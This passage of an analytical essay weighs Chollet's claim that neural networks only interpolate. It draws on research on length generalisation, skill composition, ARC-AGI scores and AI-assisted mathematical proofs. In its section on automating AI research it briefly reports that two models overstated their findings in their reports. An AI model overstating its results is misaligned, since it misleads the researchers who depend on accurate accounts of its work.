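Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues found the same trends in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned. They conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by memorised or interpolated patterns.

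The argument for this conclusion uses a standard upper bound on test loss, which rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. If the test problems never occur in training, the bound is at least twice the largest possible loss, so it is consistent with failure on new problems but does not imply it.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound because they show that a model can perform both steps and still fail to combine them. But training on only three kinds of problem does little to favour a general method for chaining steps, since a separate routine for each kind would fit the data perfectly. The models also generalised quickly to the new combination after further training in which only 0.015% of the examples came from it. This fits the claim that networks need coverage, though very little was enough here. Zhao's team acknowledge that their artificial task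 leaves out much of the variety of natural language.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a more public argument in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by much stronger ones. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and an actor may be near someone else's agent only if their own agent is there too.

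Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

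Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three. The original paper had counted those cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, and quoted one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long". When asked for a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy reliably.

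Apple's team then revised the paper, dropping Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the impossible River Crossing puzzles, but kept its conclusion. On River Crossing, most models failed with as few as three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to solve 12 disks, so a hard limit on output cannot explain failures at eight.

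A model's program for solving the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of reasoning, because standard implementations are common on the web. It does show that a model can have the right algorithm available and still fail to carry out the steps without running code.

An independent replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), settled part of the dispute by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks. Two copies working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

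On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger puzzle is easier to plan because two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, until everyone is across. This takes 197 crossings and never separates anyone from their agent. With a boat that holds three, the solution has to split pairs up, and a wrong choice may not cause a problem until several moves later. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

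Accumulated errors can explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a success rate that falls gradually with each move appears to drop suddenly when plotted against the number of disks. The table assumes 99.5% accuracy per move and no error correction.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
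| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. It gave models a rule for every move: write the move's number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, determines which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third disk moves. It shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell along the curve expected from small random errors, which suggests that the models could still reason but followed the rule imperfectly.

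Shojaee's team had tried to rule out chance by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, and the collapse remained. But a model can make occasional mistakes even when it chooses no tokens at random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are a better objection to the error account, because it made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant error rate would not predict. River Crossing also needs a different explanation, since 11 moves are too few for small errors to build up. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, which would fit the interpolation argument, though they could not check the training data.

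The pattern persisted in the next generation of models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and to models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It attributed the sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound.

### Which algorithms extend to longer inputs

Small transformers can learn some algorithms from short examples and apply them correctly to longer ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that a transformer will tend to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a simple programming language whose operations a transformer can easily learn.

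According to the summary in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers handled longer inputs than they were trained on when counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying a sequence without repeats. They did not reliably do so for addition, parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) or copying a sequence with repeats.

The two copying tasks show why the program matters. To copy C, A, T, the model can look up the letter it just wrote and output the one that follows it in the original. This works at any length. In B, A, N, A, N, A, however, the letter A occurs three times, so the model must also keep track of its position. A sequence longer than those in training will include positions that did not occur in training.

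These results show that a network trained to sort does not always need complete retraining when the lists get longer, although Chollet gives sorting as an example of a task where it does. Success may depend on which method the network learns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) found two methods in trained transformers, only one of which works on longer lists. Both can fit the training data, so training accuracy alone would not show which one a network has learned.

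The 2023 paper also achieved strong length generalisation on the difficult tasks of parity and addition, by using its conjecture to change how the problems were written.

A short program does not guarantee success. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) cautions that RASP describes what a transformer can compute more than what it will learn, and that a large network may start with many computations mixed together. Huang, Yang and colleagues gave the idea a firmer theoretical basis in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). They proved that length generalisation is possible for a broad family of problems, and their theory correctly predicted successes and failures in experiments.

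More recent theoretical work examines how long the training examples have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) looks for a length N such that training on inputs of up to N symbols is enough to get every longer input right. Its guarantees assume an idealised learning method that leaves out the details of gradient descent. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) compare using longer examples with using more of them, and find that increasing the length can be exponentially more efficient. For these tasks, a dense sample of short problems can therefore be a poor substitute for a few long ones, whereas Chollet's account of interpolation stresses dense sampling.

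### Training on gradually harder problems

A model that is reliable only slightly beyond its training range can sometimes extend that range by training on its own answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a transformer with 14 million parameters on correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. They then had the model answer 50,000 sums of 17 digits and added its answers to the training data. After more training, they repeated the process with 18 digits, and so on. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers never gave it correct answers beyond 16 digits.

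On harder tasks, the model's mistakes became training data for the next round, which led to more mistakes. For multiplication, training began with numbers of up to five digits. After seven rounds, accuracy on 6-digit by 6-digit problems was only 13.7%. The researchers then trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. For 5-digit by 6-digit problems, the average model was right 31% of the time, but 93.3% of the answers that passed this filter were correct. They also discarded unusually short answers, because incorrect ones often left out steps. With both filters, accuracy was nearly perfect up to 9 digits by 9 digits after 31 rounds.

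The same approach, again with voting, extended maze solving from shortest paths of 9 steps to shortest paths of 30. Lee's team point out that a program can check such a path much more easily than it can find one, because it only has to confirm that every move is allowed and that the path ends in the right place.

These results counter part of Dziri's pessimism about multiplication, because they came from a standard transformer. They do not show that a fixed network can generalize from 5 digits to 9, since each round moved the training distribution to slightly harder problems, in an order the researchers chose. The results are also consistent with Chollet's step 7, that a network cannot adapt once its parameters freeze, because the parameters kept changing. But the model generated the new training data itself, so people did not have to supply a dense sample of the harder problems.

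### Learning to combine known skills

Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model more freedom than training on worked solutions. The model attempts a problem, and training makes successful attempts more likely, where success usually depends only on the final answer. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new skills or just brings out existing ones.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) can teach a language model to combine skills it already has. The model first learned a set of artificial functions that transform strings, each one separately. When RL used only single functions, the model got better at those but did not learn to combine them. When RL included simple combinations, the model learned to solve combinations it had not trained on, including longer ones than any in its RL training. Ordinary next-token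 training on the same data did not have this effect. The skill also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports similar evidence from an environment where the researchers knew all the original training data. After RL, a transformer solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even when given many more attempts. This makes it less likely that RL only selected answers the model could already produce.

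Other experiments suggest that RL needs earlier training on combined problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models worked through chains of small algebra problems. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five if earlier training included chains of two, but brought no improvement if it included only separate problems. The paper describes this lack of improvement as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. A preliminary stage of training on combined functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to 50%. When none of the functions changed the string's length, accuracy was 48% after the preliminary stage and 61% after RL.

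A likely reason for the disagreement is that RL can reinforce only what a model sometimes gets right. A model that almost never completes a chain by chance gets almost no reward to learn from. A slightly better starting model or shorter chains could therefore determine whether RL appears to teach composition.

Training also improves composition on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that one depended on the answer to another, and training on pairs improved results on chains of three.

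| Model size (parameters) | RL on single problems | RL including pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Unlike the artificial experiments, this one used pretrained models, so it cannot exclude the possibility that they had met similar chains before.

### Why intermediate steps help, and when they fail

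Writing intermediate steps can replace one unfamiliar prediction with several familiar ones. *Why think step by step?* (2023) gives the example of the climate in the capital of France. Few texts may describe the climate of "the capital of France" in those words, but many mention that Paris is the capital, and others describe the climate of Paris. Once the model has written "Paris", it can combine the two facts.

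Writing out each step reduces how much a model has to learn, and the reduction grows quickly with the length of the chain. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 of the string functions from Yuan's experiments. These functions can form 576 chains of two, 13,824 chains of three and 331,776 chains of four. A model that answers directly would have to handle all those chains, while one that writes out the string after each function needs only the 24 functions and a reliable way to pass each result to the next.

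A network using this mechanism can still be interpolating, because each step can lie close to the training data even though the whole problem does not. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the model reasoned in segments and summarised its progress between them. The segments were about as long in testing as in training, but the total amount of reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. The paper calls this much simpler than ordinary length generalisation, because the model never has to handle an unusually long segment.

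The mechanism fails if the steps become unfamiliar as the problem grows. Each step of long addition uses two digits and a carry, but in a 100-digit sum the model has to find the right two digits among 200. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) proves that step-by-step reasoning has limited length generalisation if the model can use only a finite set of symbols. One difficulty is that the model cannot give every position in an ever longer input its own label. With an unlimited set of symbols, the model can in principle carry out any computation.

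Passing results along is also a skill that a model may not have learned, as the letter puzzles showed. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same problem in mathematics. After RL on separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of problems that used one skill, but almost always failed when a problem required two together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models combined skills better in programming tasks. The paper suggests that those tasks only required joining pieces of code, while the mathematics problems required a new plan for using the skills.

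Even when a model can carry out every step, it may choose the wrong one. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the number of possible moves, the length of the solution and how much of the puzzle each move depends on all limit how well a model can learn a puzzle. The order in which a model writes its answer can matter too. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value. The models generalised to more numbers and to new shapes of expression, but remained unreliable on shapes like a − (b × (c + d)), possibly because they have to write the outer numbers before the calculation in the innermost brackets.

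A model cannot solve a problem by combining familiar steps if the solution needs a step or method it does not have. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects, and handled harder versions of the same problems after RL. But their accuracy stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths. *OMEGA* found the same in most of its tests that required a new strategy.

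## Reasoning models and the claimed limit

Step 8 of Chollet's argument is that a network trained and used as a fitted curve will fail at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, no matter how much data or how many parameters it has. Experiments on small models can't settle whether this is true of the largest ones. The largest models' training data are private, but researchers can still test them on unfamiliar problems by using puzzles that their designers keep hidden, or open mathematical problems, whose solutions can't be in the training data because nobody had found them.

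### How Chollet's predictions have fared

The prediction about software has failed. In 2017 Chollet said that writing code from a product manager's description was out of reach, and the current edition of *Deep Learning with Python* still says that program synthesis, automatically searching for a program that meets a specification, can produce only very short programs. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote small software libraries for playing unfamiliar games that came with no description, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run tests of reasoning. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude released 17 million lines of code that prove the Riemann hypothesis.

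Addition is harder to judge. Chollet's textbook gives an accuracy of about 70% for state-of-the-art language models on digit addition, but it does not name a model or the length of the numbers, and it excludes models that pass the sum to a program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The 70% figure is therefore probably out of date for ordinary sums, but FrontierMath does not measure long addition without tools. Results from small models are mixed. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a transformer on its own answers, and it went from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers. That is surprising on Chollet's account, but its accuracy was still slightly short of perfect, as he would expect.

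Yuan's team used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to combine functions it had learned separately. The textbook therefore goes too far when it also describes language models as "entirely incapable of performing function composition", citing Dziri's experiments on multiplication.

The remaining prediction concerns unfamiliar puzzles, and Chollet designed the test for it.

### What the ARC tests measure

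Each task in the 2019 benchmark ARC-AGI-1 shows three or four pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, and none requires acquired knowledge such as English. Language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5, while their scores rose only from 0% to about 10%. Chollet took this as evidence that scale does not produce reasoning. But in December 2024, o3 scored 76% at about $200 per task and 88% at more than $20,000.

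ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but needs longer chains of reasoning and is harder to solve by trying every possible rule. People took five minutes per task on average. At least two untrained testers solved each task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 competition.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, so finishing a game by blind trial and error earns less.

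| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 76–88% | | | |
| May 2025 | o3 | | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

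Chollet and colleagues reported o3's 3% score in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The December 2025 figure comes from ARC Prize (2025), which also lists a score of 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refined its answers. Most of the 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's results table. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every frontier model scored under 1%, according to ARC Prize's launch paper.

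Chollet's textbook says solving ARC-AGI-2 will need "something beyond current TTA [test-time adaptation] techniques". The models that now solve it are still reasoning models. Either that prediction was wrong, or the companies that built them have found methods they have not published.

### Why the setup changes the score

The software around the model determines what information carries over from one move of a game to the next. In the standard setup, only the notes the model writes carry over. In the adapted setup, the provider's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories instead of discarding them. Neither setup includes knowledge of the games or changes the model's parameters.

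OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed in the summer about the test setup for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% because the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI responded with *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. ARC Prize replied that a common interface makes comparisons fair, but it now reports both results.

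GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory accounts for most of the difference. On the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with the reasoning setting at "none". A model that can play the games when it remembers its earlier thinking is able to work out their rules. The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what is worth writing down.

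### How strong the ARC evidence is

Astra's notes look a lot like the program-centric abstraction that Chollet thought networks lacked. The model invented a shorthand for each game. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. Others listed, in order, the changes Astra planned to make to a mechanism. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models.

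On the adapted setup, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it acknowledges in its report that this did not happen. However, this measure counts only actions within a game, not the enormous amount of data used to train the model beforehand, so the result does not affect Chollet's complaint that gradient descent needs far more data than a person does.

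Companies can also train on the public puzzles and on imitations of them, which makes the hidden puzzles closer to new examples from a known distribution. Other models' scores give some reason to worry about this. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. If doing well on the grids showed a general ability to handle novelty, these models should have done better on the games. Poor memory between moves could explain part of the drop, as it did for GPT-5.6.

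ARC Prize says that Astra's results do not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Open problems in mathematics also have clear goals, but no public practice set contains the answers.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow obeying them could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

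Quanta Magazine reported that about 10,000 agents, copies of the model working in parallel, searched for the proof. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted by Willison, they found it after 88 hours, in which they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. That is the length of a million books at 130,000 tokens each. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that lets a computer check every step.

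The agents built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working from the same programme, and there is a dispute over credit. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on November 20.

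### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture is about networks of variables in which each link has a rule that determines one variable's value from the other's. Roughly, it states that telling a network where almost all the rules can hold at once from one where almost none can is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do this unless P = NP. If the conjecture is true, many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

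OpenAI released its Unique Games proof on October 6, as one of 372 results, along with a version in Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said that it introduces a completely new construction, and compared the text to the writing of someone on psychedelics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes this reaction and adds that hardly any human had yet understood any of the proofs. Three computer scientists rushed to release a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof (*As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced*, Quanta Magazine, 2026), but OpenAI's theorem is stronger.

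### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Their positions determine how closely the count of prime numbers follows its expected value. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge and Claude completed a proof in November.

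An independent guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps.

1. Arithmetic limits how far certain sums over the primes up to x can rise above their expected size. The limit is x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, and it holds throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums above that limit somewhere in such a range, so there is no such zero.
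3. The zeta function has a symmetry that reflects one side of the line onto the other, so there are no zeros on the left either.

The last two steps use well-understood methods, but the first is difficult. Its central idea adapts Stepanov's proof of a related result, in which functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on zeros of high multiplicity, which one can produce with derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, the chain has about √X links.

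Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, but he said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Nobody has read the whole proof. Alpöge's attempt at an ordinary written version passed 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians accept the proof because software has checked it. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and several separately written checkers accepted every step (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). One checker took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification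 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

These results contradict step 8 if it is about whole AI systems. Nobody had solved the problems before, and each solution is a very long chain of exact steps. The solutions draw heavily on older work, such as Stepanov's method and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme, but they still count against step 8 because, in Chollet's account, a trained network can't recombine known ideas into something new.

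### What search and checking add

None of these systems is just a fitted function that gives one answer. Suppose a model has probability p of producing a correct solution in one attempt. In N independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.001, that is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.995% after 10,000. If p is zero, no number of attempts will help.

The successful attempt is useless unless something can pick it out. If a checker accepts all correct solutions and also 1% of wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

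0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

With a checker as strict as Lean, practically everything it accepts is correct.

Checking parts of a solution separately helps even more. If a proof needs five independent lemmas and the model has a 1% chance of proving each, one in ten billion attempts at the whole proof will succeed. If Lean can check each lemma separately, the model needs about 100 tries per lemma, or 500 in total. Tsoukalas and colleagues built a system that works this way, with a language model proposing strategies and Lean verifying the steps. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

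A numerical score can serve the same purpose as a proof checker. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with search, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

Tools deal with a different weakness. In step 6, Chollet says that smooth functions are badly suited to exact rules, but a model that can run code can write the rules as a program, which ordinary software then applies exactly. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run programs, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

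Reinforcement learning feeds the results back into the network, so a step that once took a long search can become a first guess.

Search alone cannot explain the success, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token passages. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote would cover almost none of them, so the network must have generated good steps far more often than it would have by chance.

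### Where current systems still fail

OpenAI's October release also showed how these systems perform without strict checking. According to the collection's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), not every result has a Lean version, and some of those without one "could have issues". A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 because of sign errors, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). These are a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but Chollet's account predicts mistakes like sign errors, which can make a wrong argument look right.

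Results are worse in research where ideas are expensive to test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their reports. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

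The Epoch experiment covered only one method, and stronger models have since replaced the two it tested. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent methods. The test is still useful because, unlike most mathematics, it combined a new idea with feedback that took a lot of time and resources to get.

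### Competing explanations

Someone who accepts Chollet's original argument can say that these systems interpolate and search. On this reading, every step a model proposes is close to something in its training data, and the novelty comes from trying huge numbers of combinations and keeping those that pass a check. The origins of the Navier–Stokes proof fit this well, as does OpenAI's enormous use of tokens. But nobody outside the companies can measure how close a proposed step is to the training data. This explanation will fit any success unless its supporters say in advance which problems are too far from that data to solve. Hasson's "interpolation zone" could fit any success in the same way.

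Chollet's explanation has changed more than the slogan about curve fitting suggests. The textbook now credits o3 with the first signs of "genuine fluid intelligence" in an AI model. It attributes such progress to test-time adaptation and describes program synthesis as the most promising branch of that approach. It also proposes that the space of useful programs may be smooth enough for a network to learn an intuition for where to search. Astra's notes and game-specific libraries fit that description closely. ARC Prize's September report, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is more favourable than his comments in March. The report calls Astra a "step-function change" and a step towards generalisation, though not general intelligence.

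This explanation preserves the diagnosis by limiting it to networks that answer in one pass. The narrower diagnosis may well be right, but it covers few of the systems people now use. The line between plain language models and reasoning models has also blurred, since Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning setting at "none". Even then, the model acted, observed and kept track of the game over many turns, so it wasn't working in a single pass.

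A more dismissive view is that the distinction between interpolation and reasoning no longer predicts anything. If it did, people should have been able to use it to tell which famous problems would resist AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that until November one could suspect AI of solving problems that happened to suit it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If so, AI's success would depend on whether the problem has a reliable test, whatever its distance from the training data.

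Testability explains the contrast between formal proofs and unchecked manuscripts better than novelty does, since the same model produced both. But it does not fully explain Epoch's result, because that task could also be tested, by measuring how much a training method improves a model. The difference may be that Lean can reject a bad lemma almost at once with little compute, while testing an idea about training takes a compute-intensive experiment and gives a noisier result. A model then gets far fewer attempts, so its first guesses have to be better.
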